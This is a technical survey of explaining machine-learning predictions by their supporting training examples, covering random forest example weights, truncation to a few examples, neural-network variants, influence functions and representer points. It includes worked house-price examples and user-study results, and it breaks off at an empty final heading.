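# Judging a Black-Box Model's Prediction by the Training Examples That Support It

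## What it means to explain a prediction by its training examples

An example-based explanation of a prediction is a small set of cases from the model's training data, shown to the user as the basis for that prediction. People gave reasons this way long before computers. An estate agent who values a house at 410,000 will usually point to the prices of similar houses nearby, and a client who knows nothing about valuation formulas can still object that one of those houses has a much bigger garden.

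A model can take over the agent's job. Someone collects a few thousand past sales to use as training examples, each consisting of an object (the house) and a label (its sale price). The model works only from features, which are measurements of the house such as floor area, number of bedrooms, year of construction and distance to the station. Training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the known prices. The model can then output a price for a house that has not sold yet, and this output is the prediction. When the answer is a category rather than a number, such as which digit an image shows, the label is called a class and the model is called a classifier. The client can check a model by hand if it is a short formula, but nobody can usefully follow the computation of a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, or of several hundred decision trees averaged together,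 so people call these black-box models.

There are two common ways to explain the 410,000 prediction. A feature-based explanation scores the parts of the input. Here, the floor area added 60,000 to the average price and the busy road took off 15,000. An example-based explanation instead shows supporting examples, often with an example weight for each, which measures how much that sale contributed. Suppose three sales at 400,000, 430,000 and 405,000 have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then 0.5 × 400,000 + 0.3 × 430,000 + 0.2 × 405,000 = 410,000, and the client can see everything that went into the figure. Only some models' predictions can be broken down exactly like this. For others the weights are estimates, and the explanation has lower fidelity, meaning it matches what the model actually computes less closely.

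For houses, it hardly matters whether an explanation uses features or examples, since a buyer knows what floor area is. Examples become more attractive as the features become harder to read. Chemists often describe a molecule to a model by a Morgan fingerprint, a row of perhaps 1,024 zeros and ones in which each position records whether certain small groups of atoms occur. A score for position 611 means nothing to a chemist until software traces it back to a fragment, and several unrelated fragments can share one position. A chemist can read a drawing of a similar molecule directly. Similarly, a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and none means anything alone. Software can colour the pixels that mattered most, but the viewer still has to guess why they mattered.

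Training examples are a less obvious fit for explaining predictions about text. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) chose highlighted words instead for their experiments on product reviews, because a reader would have to work out how each training example related to the review.

### Boström's claim

Boström (2023) writes in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* that even a user who does not know which features the model uses can look over "the actual objects that constitute the basis for the prediction" and reason about them. A random forest is a set of decision trees whose averaged prediction equals a weighted sum of training labels. Boström trained one to predict lipophilicity, roughly how readily a compound dissolves in a fatty solvent rather than in water, using a dataset of 4,200 compounds described by fingerprints. One illustration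 shows a test molecule next to the five training molecules with the highest weights, each with its measured value, and highlights the atoms in the training molecules that the test molecule lacks.

That is a modest claim, since it means only that the user has something to reason about, not that the user will reach a conclusion. A second illustration goes a little further. The forest classifies a handwritten 7 as a 2, and Boström suggests that a user could look at the five supporting digits and reason about whether the prediction is reliable. No users took part in either case. The paper leaves the usability of the explanations in practical tasks to future research and requires that the training examples be presentable in an accessible form, such as images. The highlighted atoms also give the user a computed comparison in addition to the examples, so if chemists did well with this display, it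 would be hard to know whether the examples or the highlighting helped them.

Boström left user studies for later, as is common in this field. Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, cites a survey of 1,102 papers on explaining models by examples after the fact, in which Keane and Kenny found fewer than five with adequate user testing. More recently, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a score for how well a handful of training documents accounts for a model's output. They also leave it to dedicated user studies to test whether the documents help anyone.

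### Where the idea comes from

The idea has its roots in case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that grew out of work by Roger Schank and his students at Yale in the early 1980s. In the standard description, a case-based program solves a new problem in four steps: retrieve a similar past case, adapt and reuse its solution, revise the solution if it fails, and retain the result for next time. The program's answer can be explained by showing the retrieved case, because the program used that case to produce the answer.

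Neural networks don't store their training cases, so they have none to retrieve as explanations. Caruana and colleagues (1999), in *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods*, proposed using the trained model to measure similarity between cases. Their method finds and shows the training cases that the network or decision tree processes most similarly to the new one. They had medicine in mind, where training and practice make people good at interpreting cases.

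Nugent and Cunningham made the fullest early argument for this approach in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (2005). At the time, people usually explained a black-box model by fitting a set of rules to its outputs, but the rules were either too crude to be faithful or too long to read. They argued that cases avoid this trade-off because a case looks equally simple however complicated the model is. They added that people readily accept analogies in some domains, and that users have little reason to dispute a case because it really happened.

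The last point is weaker than it looks, because the fact that a sale down the road happened does not show that it affected the valuation. Dodge makes this objection forcefully, arguing that case-based explanation, which keeps only the retrieve and reuse steps, misdescribes any model that does not itself decide by nearest neighbours (the training examples closest to the new object under some measure of distance). The objection does not apply to Boström's weights, since they are the actual arithmetic of a random forest's prediction, but most black-box models offer nothing so exact. Nugent and Cunningham themselves saw a different problem. A similarity measure can contain a good deal of expert knowledge, and a novice without that knowledge may not see why a case is relevant.

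In psychology, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people classify things by comparing them with remembered instances rather than with a rule or an average. In Nosofsky's later version, the probability that a person puts an object in category A is the object's summed similarity to the remembered members of A, divided by its summed similarity to all remembered instances. This is a weighted vote of labelled examples, much like the house valuation above. If the theory is right, example-based explanations should suit people. But the theory describes people using their own memories and sense of similarity, whereas an example-based explanation shows them someone else's examples, chosen by a measure they may not share.

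### What "helps the user" can mean

Microsoft's design guidance for AI products recommends showing users similar examples, on the grounds that users then understand the system's reasoning quickly, trust it more, can predict what it will do and can troubleshoot it. These are different benefits, and an experiment has to pick one. Apart from trust, four benefits matter for a user of the house model.

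- *Predicting the model's output.* After seeing some valuations with their supporting sales, the client guesses what the model will output for the next house, whether or not that figure is sensible. Researchers call the test forward prediction. How far explanations of any kind help people anticipate a system remains an open question in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026).
- *Telling right outputs from wrong ones.* The client sees a valuation and has to say whether it is badly off.
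- *Making better decisions.* The client makes an offer, and the offer turns out closer to the market price than it would have been otherwise.
- *Finding faults in the data.* One of the supporting sales went through at 40,000, because a parent sold to a child or because somebody dropped a zero. The person who maintains the data corrects or removes it.

The list leaves out the client's own sense of having understood because that sense can mislead. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a study of explanations that language models write about themselves, participants became much more confident in predicting GPT-4's answers, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points.

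Success at one of the four need not carry over to the others, partly for logical reasons. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) write *f* for the function that gives the true answer, *g* for the model, and *z* for the model's error, which is 1 where *f(x)* and *g(x)* differ and 0 elsewhere. Forward prediction tests a person's grasp of *g*, spotting mistakes tests their grasp of *z*, and decisions test their grasp of *f*. A person can learn about *g* from an explanation computed from *g* alone. But Chen and colleagues prove that once the person has seen the prediction, such an explanation cannot improve their grasp of *f* or *z* unless they bring some knowledge of the task. They give the example of an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the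 model files texts with this string under sports, but not whether that label is correct.

Supporting examples do not fit the theorem perfectly, because each one carries a label that somebody observed in the world, and that label is evidence about *f*. A client who knows nothing about houses can still notice that the five supporting sales range from 200,000 to 700,000, and start to doubt the valuation. It is hard to tell in the abstract how much this evidence helps, since the model has already learned from the same labels.

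Whether an explanation helps also depends on the kind of task. Chen and colleagues separate emulation tasks, where human judgment defines the right answer (naming the object in a photograph), from discovery tasks, where people do not know the answer (whether a defendant will reoffend). Predicting house prices is also a discovery task. In a pure emulation task, a person who sees the prediction already knows whether it is right, so an explanation adds nothing.

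When there are more than two possible answers, a person can spot every error a model makes and still answer many questions wrongly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of two people who classify images into 1,000 classes, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%. They are assisted by a model that is right only 10% of the time, and both can tell perfectly when it is right. They accept its correct answers and classify the remaining images themselves, so their expected accuracies are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

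Another reason is attention. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* that a forward-prediction test forces people to study the explanation, because its questions are about the model. Someone making a decision can skip the explanation, and often will.

Fault-finding may even conflict with the other uses. Schoenegger and Roth note that the training examples with the highest estimated influence on a prediction are often outliers or mislabelled cases, and that the same few tend to turn up for many different predictions. This helps someone cleaning a dataset but is almost useless to a client who wants to know why the model predicted a price of 410,000 for a particular house.

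### Reliance and the right comparison

Studies of decisions count two kinds of mistake, following the model when it is wrong (overreliance) and overriding it when it is right (underreliance). Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person may have to rely on a system they distrust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that researchers do not agree on how to define or score it.

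Fok and Weld object more fundamentally to scoring reliance by outcome. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, the model predicts that both will repay, and one defaults. Scored by outcome, a loan officer who followed the model both times relied on it appropriately once and overrelied once, although nothing distinguished the two cases beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the model on cases where it is likely to do better than the person would. This definition seems better, but it is harder to measure because it requires estimating how well the person and the model would each do on a given kind of case.

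Another, demanding standard is complementary performance, which requires a person with a model to do better than either does alone. In one experiment that Bansal and colleagues tabulate, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model that provided explanations. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so the assistance improved people's accuracy but did not meet this standard.

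A study of explanations also needs a control group that sees the prediction without an explanation, because a good model's prediction is useful by itself. Any difference between people who see explained predictions and people who have no model includes the benefit of the prediction itself. Buçinca and colleagues tested all three conditions on a task about the fat content of meals. People answered correctly 46% of the time with no model, 68% with the prediction alone and 74% with an explanation added. Without the prediction-only group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points instead of 6. The 6-point difference is also a rough estimate, because the two control groups had only 18 and 19 people.

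Forward prediction needs a different control, because showing people the model's prediction would give away the answer. The control group instead sees the same inputs without the explanations. For decisions, Bansal and colleagues set a stricter test by also showing the control group the model's confidence, a single number that most classifiers already produce. Supporting examples take longer to read than a percentage, so they should improve decisions more than the confidence score does.

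## Models whose predictions are exact weighted sums of training labels

A random forest's prediction can be divided exactly among training examples, just as the 410,000 valuation was divided among three sales. The reason is easiest to see in a single decision tree, which sorts houses by a series of yes-or-no tests on their features, such as whether the floor area exceeds 90 square metres, until each house reaches an end point called a leaf. To value a new house, the tree applies the same tests and outputs the average price of the training sales in the leaf the house reaches. If the leaf holds four sales, each contributes a quarter of its price, and the sales in other leaves contribute nothing.

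A forest averages many such trees. They differ because each grows from its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, so one sale may enter a tree's sample twice and another not at all. In each tree, let *n* be the number of entries in the leaf that the new house reaches, and let *b* be how many of them are copies of a particular sale. The sale's weight in that tree is *b*/*n*, which is zero if the sale is missing from the tree's sample or sits in another leaf. Its weight in a forest of *T* trees is the average:

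*w* = (*b*₁/*n*₁ + *b*₂/*n*₂ + … ) / *T*

The prediction is then *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … over all the training sales, where each *y* is a sale's price and each *w* is that sale's weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Boström took this formula from Meinshausen's 2006 work, which used it to forecast ranges of outcomes, and adapted it to explain single predictions.

Suppose a forest has three trees. In tree 1, the new house lands in a leaf with sale A (400,000) and sale B (440,000). In tree 2, the leaf holds two copies of A and one of sale C (430,000). In tree 3, it holds C and sale D (370,000). The trees output 420,000, 410,000 and 400,000, so the forest outputs their mean, 410,000.

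| Sale | Price | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 7/18 |
| B | 440,000 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 3/18 |
| C | 430,000 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/18 |
| D | 370,000 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/18 |

The weighted sum of the training labels, (7 × 400,000 + 3 × 440,000 + 5 × 430,000 + 3 × 370,000) / 18, is also 410,000. Classification works the same way if each label is written as a row of zeros with a single one in the position of its class. If training digits labelled 7 have 60% of the weight, the forest gives the new digit a 60% probability of being a 7.

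Random forest software has long offered a similar measure called proximity, the share of trees in which two objects land in the same leaf. In the example, A and C each share a leaf with the new house in two trees, and B and D each do so in one. Scaling those counts to add up to one gives a weighted sum of 411,667, which differs from the forest's prediction because proximity ignores how many sales are in each leaf and how many copies of each sale it holds. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, corrected the measure by dividing by the size of the leaf, and proved that the corrected version matches the forest's predictions exactly. According to *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024), no other nearest-neighbour weights do so. A display of "most similar cases" built on the older measure may therefore rank the training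 examples differently from how the forest weights them.

### What an example weight measures

In *AXIL*, Geertsema and Lu (2023) interpret each weight as the amount the prediction would change if that example's label rose by one unit and the trees stayed the same. If A had sold for 18,000 more, the valuation would be 7,000 higher.

The condition about the trees matters because the weights fully explain the final averaging but not how the trees were built. The price of A also helped determine which tests the trees apply, so deleting A and retraining could change the trees and shift the valuation by a quite different amount. Influence functions try to estimate that kind of effect. A sale with zero weight can matter too. For example, tree 1 might separate houses with large gardens from the rest only because one mansion sold for two million. The mansion would not appear in the explanation, but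 without it the new house might have been grouped with different sales.

Linear regression also has exact weights of this kind, as does gradient boosting when it predicts numbers and trains on squared error. Boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Boosting's weights can be negative, which makes it harder to present the weighted training examples as comparable cases.

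A small example shows how that happens. Suppose the first tree puts sales 1 and 2 in one leaf and sale 3 in another. It values sales 1 and 2 at their average, which leaves sale 2 with an error of (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/2 and sale 3 with none. The second tree puts sales 2 and 3 together and adds the average of their errors, (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/4, to the value of each. A new house that lands beside sale 3 both times is then worth *y*₃ + (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/4. The weights of the three sales are −1/4, 1/4 and 1, and the more sale 1 fetched, the lower the valuation. (Real boosting adds only a fraction of each correction, but the subtraction remains.)

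Geertsema and Lu found a fast way to compute these weights. With 100 trees and ten million training rows, explaining ten predictions took about two minutes. They also tested whether the weights predict the effect of deleting examples and retraining, although the weights were not designed for this. On 20 datasets, they deleted the examples with the largest weights (up to 2% of the training data), retrained, and measured how far the prediction moved. On 14 of the datasets, it moved further than when they deleted the examples chosen by any of three other methods for boosted trees.

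*LGB+* (2026) applies the method to economic forecasts made by a model that combines boosted trees with linear terms, and lists the past quarters that carry the most weight in a particular forecast. One such forecast was for the change in the gap between long-term and short-term US interest rates at the end of 2024. The model predicted 0.72, and the outcome was 0.93. This seems a good use of the method, since economists know a great deal about individual quarters that is not in the model's inputs.

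Most boosted classifiers and ordinary neural networks do not produce predictions that are exact weighted sums of training labels. Geertsema and Lu prove that no fixed set of weights works for a broad class of networks, because changing a training label changes the network's inner layers, so the prediction responds nonlinearly. *LGB+* repeats a claim that the vast majority of machine-learning predictions can be written as weighted averages of training outcomes. For neural networks, that can be true only in a weaker sense, with weights that change when the labels do.

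### How many examples carry weight

An exact explanation doesn't help if it is too long to read. Boström's forest for predicting lipophilicity, with 100 trees and 1,024-digit fingerprints, used an average of 54 training molecules per prediction. When Boström used the same data to predict only whether a compound was above average, the number rose to 566. Trees that predict a class can stop splitting once every molecule in a leaf has the same label, so their leaves hold far more molecules than those of trees that predict numbers, which keep splitting until their leaves are tiny.

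Other settings also affect the length of the list. Going from 100 trees to 1,500 lengthened it from 54 molecules to 323 and barely improved the predictions. Requiring at least 30 molecules in every leaf lengthened it to 978 and made the predictions clearly worse. Surprisingly, more training data shortened the list when the forest predicted numbers, from 62 molecules with 500 training examples to 54 with 3,500, so training on less data doesn't reliably shorten explanations. None of these settings makes the list short enough for a chemist to take in at a glance.

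Boström's solution is to change how the forest predicts. The modified forest uses only the *k* examples with the largest weights and rescales those weights to sum to one. In the three-tree example, keeping two sales gives A a weight of 7/12 and C a weight of 5/12, so the valuation becomes 412,500.

Boström tested this with forests of 500 trees on lipophilicity again, this time using 8,192-digit fingerprints, and on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The error for lipophilicity is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is roughly how far a typical prediction is from the true value.

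| Examples kept | Lipophilicity: share of original weight | Lipophilicity: RMSE | MNIST: share of original weight | MNIST: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.988 | 0.8% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 48.1% | 0.822 | 2.9% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 0.803 | 4.8% | 97.4% |
| 15 | 64.4% | 0.796 | 6.4% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 81.8% | 0.788 | 14.0% | 98.4% |
| All | 100% | 0.796 | 100% | 97.2% |

The full forests used an average of 137.5 training molecules or 5,846.9 training digits per prediction. Using only 15 molecules worked as well as using all of them, and using only 10 digits worked slightly better, even though those 10 held under 5% of the original weight.

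Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, studied the same truncation and suggest why discarding 95% of the weight can help. Weights are estimates, and if the large ones are accurate while the many small ones are mostly noise, dropping the small ones removes more noise than information. If the small weights are accurate too, truncation does harm. They evaluated forecasts of the whole range of outcomes on 18 datasets with numeric outcomes. Keeping 20 examples matched the full forest in the median case, and keeping 50 was slightly better. Keeping only three to five could make the forecasts significantly worse.

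Koster and Krüger give the example of predicting the salary of a 47-year-old German man who works in finance. The full forest gives weight to 171 survey records and predicts 84,705 euros. The top five records hold 47% of the weight, and the prediction from those five alone is 84,184 euros. The man earned 83,279. Truncation works well here, but the five salaries range from 51,608 to 100,433 euros, and three of the five records are the man's own answers from earlier years. Koster and Krüger reasonably see nothing wrong with predicting a salary from past salaries, but a reader who assumed the records came from five independent people would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

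### What the short list explains

*Interpretable by Design* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) describes the tradeoffs in choosing how many examples to use and show. A system can predict from all the relevant examples and show them all, which may overwhelm the reader. It can predict from all of them but show only a few, which lowers the explanation's fidelity. Or it can predict from only a few and show those, which may lower accuracy.

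Boström takes the last approach and correctly says that the five examples shown fully explain the prediction they accompany, but that prediction comes from the modified forest. Suppose a post office already runs the full digit forest and adds a panel showing the five training images with the most weight. Those images hold about 3% of the weight behind an average prediction, and the other 97% could outweigh them. To get an exact explanation from five images, the post office would have to replace the full forest's predictions with the five-example ones, which would raise its error rate from 2.8% to 4.8%.

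Boström's five-example illustrations come from this weaker predictor, including the 7 that it misclassified as a 2. The full forest may have classified that digit correctly. The loss of accuracy is smaller for molecules, where the RMSE is about 3% higher. Using ten training examples for digits or fifteen for molecules would have lost no accuracy, so the only reason to stop at five is that people may not want to look at more.

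Instead of keeping a fixed number of examples, Boström also tried keeping as many as it takes to reach a set share of the weight, which makes the list shorter for clear-cut cases than for unclear ones. Reaching 70% of the weight took 31 molecules on average, with an RMSE of 0.792. For digits, reaching even 10% of the weight took 52 images. This version is easier to defend as an account of the original forest, but the lists for digits are hardly short.

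### Replacing a network's last step

Ordinary neural networks do not compute predictions as exact weighted sums of training labels, but they can be modified to do so. Most layers of a network classifier turn the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the last layer converts the embedding into class probabilities. Several methods keep the embedding and replace the last layer with a weighted sum of training labels.

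*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) trains the network with the replacement already in place. A training example whose embedding lies at distance *d* from the new input's embedding gets a raw weight of exp(−*d*²). The probability of a class is the total raw weight of its examples divided by the total raw weight of all the examples. Suppose there are only three training images, two of trousers at distances 0.5 and 1 and one of a dress at distance 2. Their raw weights are 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, so the model assigns trousers a probability of about 98%. Because weight falls steeply with distance, training has to place images of the same class close together in the embedding.

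On nine datasets of tables, images and text, the modified networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones of the same size, except in classifying types of forest cover, where accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. Training took about 50% longer per pass through the data. The system also has to keep the training examples, or at least their embeddings and labels, which may be a problem if the data are private.

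The raw weights also show how familiar an input is. An ordinary last layer always produces probabilities that add up to one, so an input unlike anything in the training data can still get a confident answer. Card and colleagues trained both kinds of network on six of the seven forest types, then tested them on the seventh. They scored each input from 0 to 1 by how normal it looked compared with examples held back from training. Inputs of the missing type averaged 0.9 when the score used the ordinary network's class probabilities, and 0.2 when it used the modified network's raw weights. Low raw weights can therefore warn that an input is unfamiliar, even if nobody looks at the training examples themselves.

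The full explanation is again a sum over the whole training set, so showing only part of it may misrepresent the prediction. Card and colleagues measured how often the five nearest examples alone would give the same label as the full model. The two labels matched 98% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, but only 84% of the time on questions from a programming forum and 77% on forest cover. Using 100 examples raised agreement on forest cover only to 83%. A five-example display would therefore point to a different label from the model's for almost a quarter of the forest cover inputs, unless the examples were chosen to match the model's label.

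A deeper limit, which Card and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method does not explain why the network places two inputs close together. The forest's weights don't explain why its tests group two inputs either, but one can at least read the tests in a given tree. Here the embedding does nearly all of the classification, and computing the exact weighted sum is close to looking up the neighbours.

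### Adding the examples after training

Retraining a large model that already works takes a lot of compute. The *wrapper boxes* of Su and colleagues keep the trained network unchanged and fit a simple classifier to the embeddings from its second-to-last layer. One version takes a vote among the nearest neighbours, another uses a single decision tree, and a third groups the training examples into two or three clusters and gives each new text the label of the closest cluster.

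Su and colleagues tried this on three language models with two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With nearest neighbours, accuracy always stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. But the kinds of mistakes can change even when accuracy doesn't. With BART-large, using a decision tree barely changed accuracy on the toxicity task, but the share of toxic statements caught fell from 70% to 60%.

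Su and colleagues state that the examples explain the wrapper, not the network inside it, and that the two often give different answers. Using the wrapper's neighbours to explain the original network's predictions therefore gives only an approximate explanation.

They also tested whether someone could contest a decision by challenging the training data behind it. For each test statement, they looked for a set of training examples whose removal would change the wrapper's answer. With nearest neighbours they always found one, but for toxic statements the median set held 211 examples. If a user had the few statements shown on the screen removed, others with the same label would usually replace them. The answer therefore hardly depends on any single supporting example, even though the supporting examples are exactly the ones the wrapper used.

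Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, carry the forest work over to image networks with a similar method, EBE-DNN:

1. Choose a layer of the trained network and compute the embedding of every training image at that layer.
2. Compute the embedding of the new image at the same layer.
3. Find the *k* training images whose embeddings are most similar to it.
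4. Output the most common label among them, and show them as the explanation, each with a weight of 1/*k*.

With ten neighbours, every weight is 0.1, so the weights show only the vote count. The tenth image counts as much as the first, even if it is much further away. The user also cannot tell from these weights whether the new image is close to any training image, which raw weights would show. Dong and colleagues mention weighting by distance as future work.

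They tested EBE-DNN on ResNet18, a fairly small image network with 20 convolutional layers by their count. Accuracy depended little on the number of neighbours but heavily on the choice of layer. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the neighbour vote often beat the network itself, with middle layers doing best. On CIFAR-10 it matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15. The method offers no way to predict this pattern, so a user has to try the layers. Picking the best of the 20 by accuracy on the test images would probably overstate the method's accuracy a little.

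The choice of layer also determines which examples the user sees, since each layer has its own nearest neighbours. Dong and colleagues' main illustrations, including one of an automobile, use layer 14, which is not one of the two layers they report as matching the network on those photographs. Like Boström's five digits, these examples may come from a less accurate predictor than a company would want to use. The method also searches the whole training set for every prediction, which is slow when the dataset is large or the embeddings are long.

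Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, go back to training everything together and let the network learn more about each training example. Each example has its own radius, which sets how close a new input must be to activate it, and its own weight, which sets how strongly it then counts towards its class. The model multiplies activation, weight and label for each example, adds up the results for each class, and outputs the class with the highest total. For the film review sentence "I loved looking at this movie", the most active training example was "I loved this film", with an activation of 0.47. The next most active, at 0.17, was a joke mocking a film, which had a negative label.

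On CIFAR-10, the method was right 68.8% of the time, against 68.9% for an ordinary network with the same early layers. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 86.7% and 87.5%. The results are close, but the ordinary network was weak, with only two convolutional layers. Card and colleagues' version of ResNet18 reached about 90% on CIFAR-10 in 2019, with or without example weighting. Ye and colleagues also used accuracy on the test images to decide when to stop training, which makes all their figures somewhat optimistic.

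Joint training seems to be necessary for photographs. When Ye and colleagues applied their method to a fixed, already trained embedding, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 58.5%, below the 64.7% of a plain nearest-neighbour vote on the same embedding. For short film reviews with two possible labels, the fixed embedding did better than joint training, so there is no general rule yet.

The model compares each new photograph with only 500 images sampled from the 50,000 in the training set, to keep the computation manageable. The explanation accurately describes that calculation, but the sample will usually not include the training image most like the new photograph.

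## Finding and choosing supporting examples for a neural network

A company can leave a working network unchanged and attach training examples to each prediction afterwards. It may prefer this to replacing the network's last layer or wrapping the network in a second classifier, even though those changes would give exact explanations. Some methods rank the training examples by how similar their embeddings are to the new object's. Others estimate how much each example affected the prediction through training. Because these are different quantities, the top example in one ranking can come last in the other.

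### Neighbours in the embedding

The simplest approach keeps the network's own prediction and illustrates it with the training examples nearest to the new object in the embedding, found in much the same way as in EBE-DNN. The distance between the new object *x* and a training example *z* is ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*)‖, where *f*(*x*) and *f*(*z*) are their embeddings.

Plain distance counts every number in the embedding equally, although some matter much more to the prediction than others. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, address this with what they call a twin system. The network makes the predictions, and a separate nearest-neighbour program, working from the same training data, explains them using feature weights taken from the network. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*,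 compared several ways of getting those weights in two experiments, and their own method, COLE, performed best. COLE multiplies each number in the embedding by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, and compares the resulting contributions.

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, whose connections to the predicted class have weights of 2 and 0.1. The new image has the embedding (3, 1), and training images P and Q have (3, 5) and (2, 1). Q is closer to the new image by plain distance (1 against 4). Multiplying each number by its weight gives contributions of (6, 0.1) for the new image, (6, 0.5) for P and (4, 0.1) for Q. P is closer when we measure distance between contributions (0.4 against 2).

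According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), this method finds neighbours that the network assigns to the same class as the new object, for similar reasons. The neighbours' vote then matches the network's prediction more often, which improves fidelity. But a user will rarely see an example that supports another class, even when the network nearly chose that class.

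In one example from Keane and Kenny, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and its nearest neighbours in the training data are zeros that closely resemble cursive sixes. Keane and Kenny conclude that the mistake was reasonable given the training data. That is plausible, but similarity can't show that those zeros caused the mistake. To find out, someone would have to remove them and retrain the network.

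### Estimating the effect of removing an example

Retraining a network once for every training example would take too long. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining.

Training searches for parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) that make the average loss small, where the loss measures how badly the network does on one example. The gradient of the loss is a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Let *g*ₓ be the gradient for the new object, *g*_z the gradient for a training example *z*, and *n* the number of training examples. Removing *z* and retraining would change the loss on the new object by roughly

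(1/*n*) *g*ₓ · *H*⁻¹ *g*_z

Here *H* is the Hessian, a table describing how the average loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives more influence to examples that pull the parameters in directions that raise the loss on the other examples only slightly. If the result is positive, removing *z* would raise the loss, so *z* supports the prediction, and if it is negative, *z* opposes it. The true label of a new object is unknown, so an explanation uses the loss for the label the network predicted.

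This can differ a lot from similarity. For example, suppose a model values houses at a fixed rate per square metre, fitted to three sales by least squares. The best rate is 4,000, so it values a new house of 100 square metres at 400,000. The same formula can estimate changes in the valuation itself if *g*ₓ is the gradient of the valuation instead of the loss.

| Sale | Floor area | Price | Model's valuation of the sale | New house's valuation if the sale is removed | Influence function's estimate |
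|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 m² | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| B | 200 m² | 1,100,000 | 800,000 | 340,000 | 357,000 |
| C | 300 m² | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 520,000 | 443,000 |

The sales rank A, B, C by similarity to the new house, but C, B, A by the effect of removing them. Sale A has exactly the same floor area as the new house, but removing it changes nothing because the model already fits it perfectly, so its gradient is zero. The influence function gets the directions of the effects right but their sizes wrong, because it assumes a tiny change to the data and each sale here is a third of the data. The estimate would usually be much closer with thousands of sales.

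The rankings differ on real data too. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) compared the most influential training images with the nearest neighbours for a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the two lists shared about 1% of their images. For a simple model of handwritten digits, the overlap was under 3%. Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made their model less sure that another 7 was a 7, which pixel similarity would not reveal.

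### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, combine similarity and training effect in one weight. They start from the score that a network computes for each class just before it converts the scores to probabilities. Under certain conditions, this score is an exact sum over the training examples:

score = *α*₁ (*f*₁ · *f*ₓ) + *α*₂ (*f*₂ · *f*ₓ) + …

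Each *f* is an embedding from the second-to-last layer, and the product *f*ᵢ · *f*ₓ is large when training example *i* and the new object have similar embeddings. The factor *α*ᵢ equals −1/(2*λn*) times the rate at which the loss on example *i* changes with the score, where *λ* sets the strength of a penalty on large weights in the last layer. *α*ᵢ is therefore close to zero for examples that the network already fits well. An example contributes much only if it has both a similar embedding and a large *α*. Its weight is its contribution to the class score, and a negative weight lowers the score.

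The conditions are that the last layer was trained with this penalty and until the gradient was practically zero. Few existing networks meet them, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the original layer's outputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the refitted outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals, but strictly speaking, the weights explain the refitted network rather than the original. In this version, *α*ᵢ depends on the network's own output for example *i*, not directly on the example's label.

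The method is fast. After seven seconds of refitting, it took 0.1 seconds to weight all the CIFAR-10 training images for one prediction, while influence functions took 267 seconds. However, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the weights depend only on the final embedding, whereas influence functions can take in the whole model. The weights therefore don't reflect how an example shaped the earlier layers that form that embedding.

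Negative weights can be informative. Yeh and colleagues' animal classifier misclassified 15 of 181 antelope photographs, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the antelope score. Each of the four showed antelopes with another animal and was labelled as that other animal. Nearest neighbours chosen to match the prediction would be more pictures of deer.

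### Tracing the training

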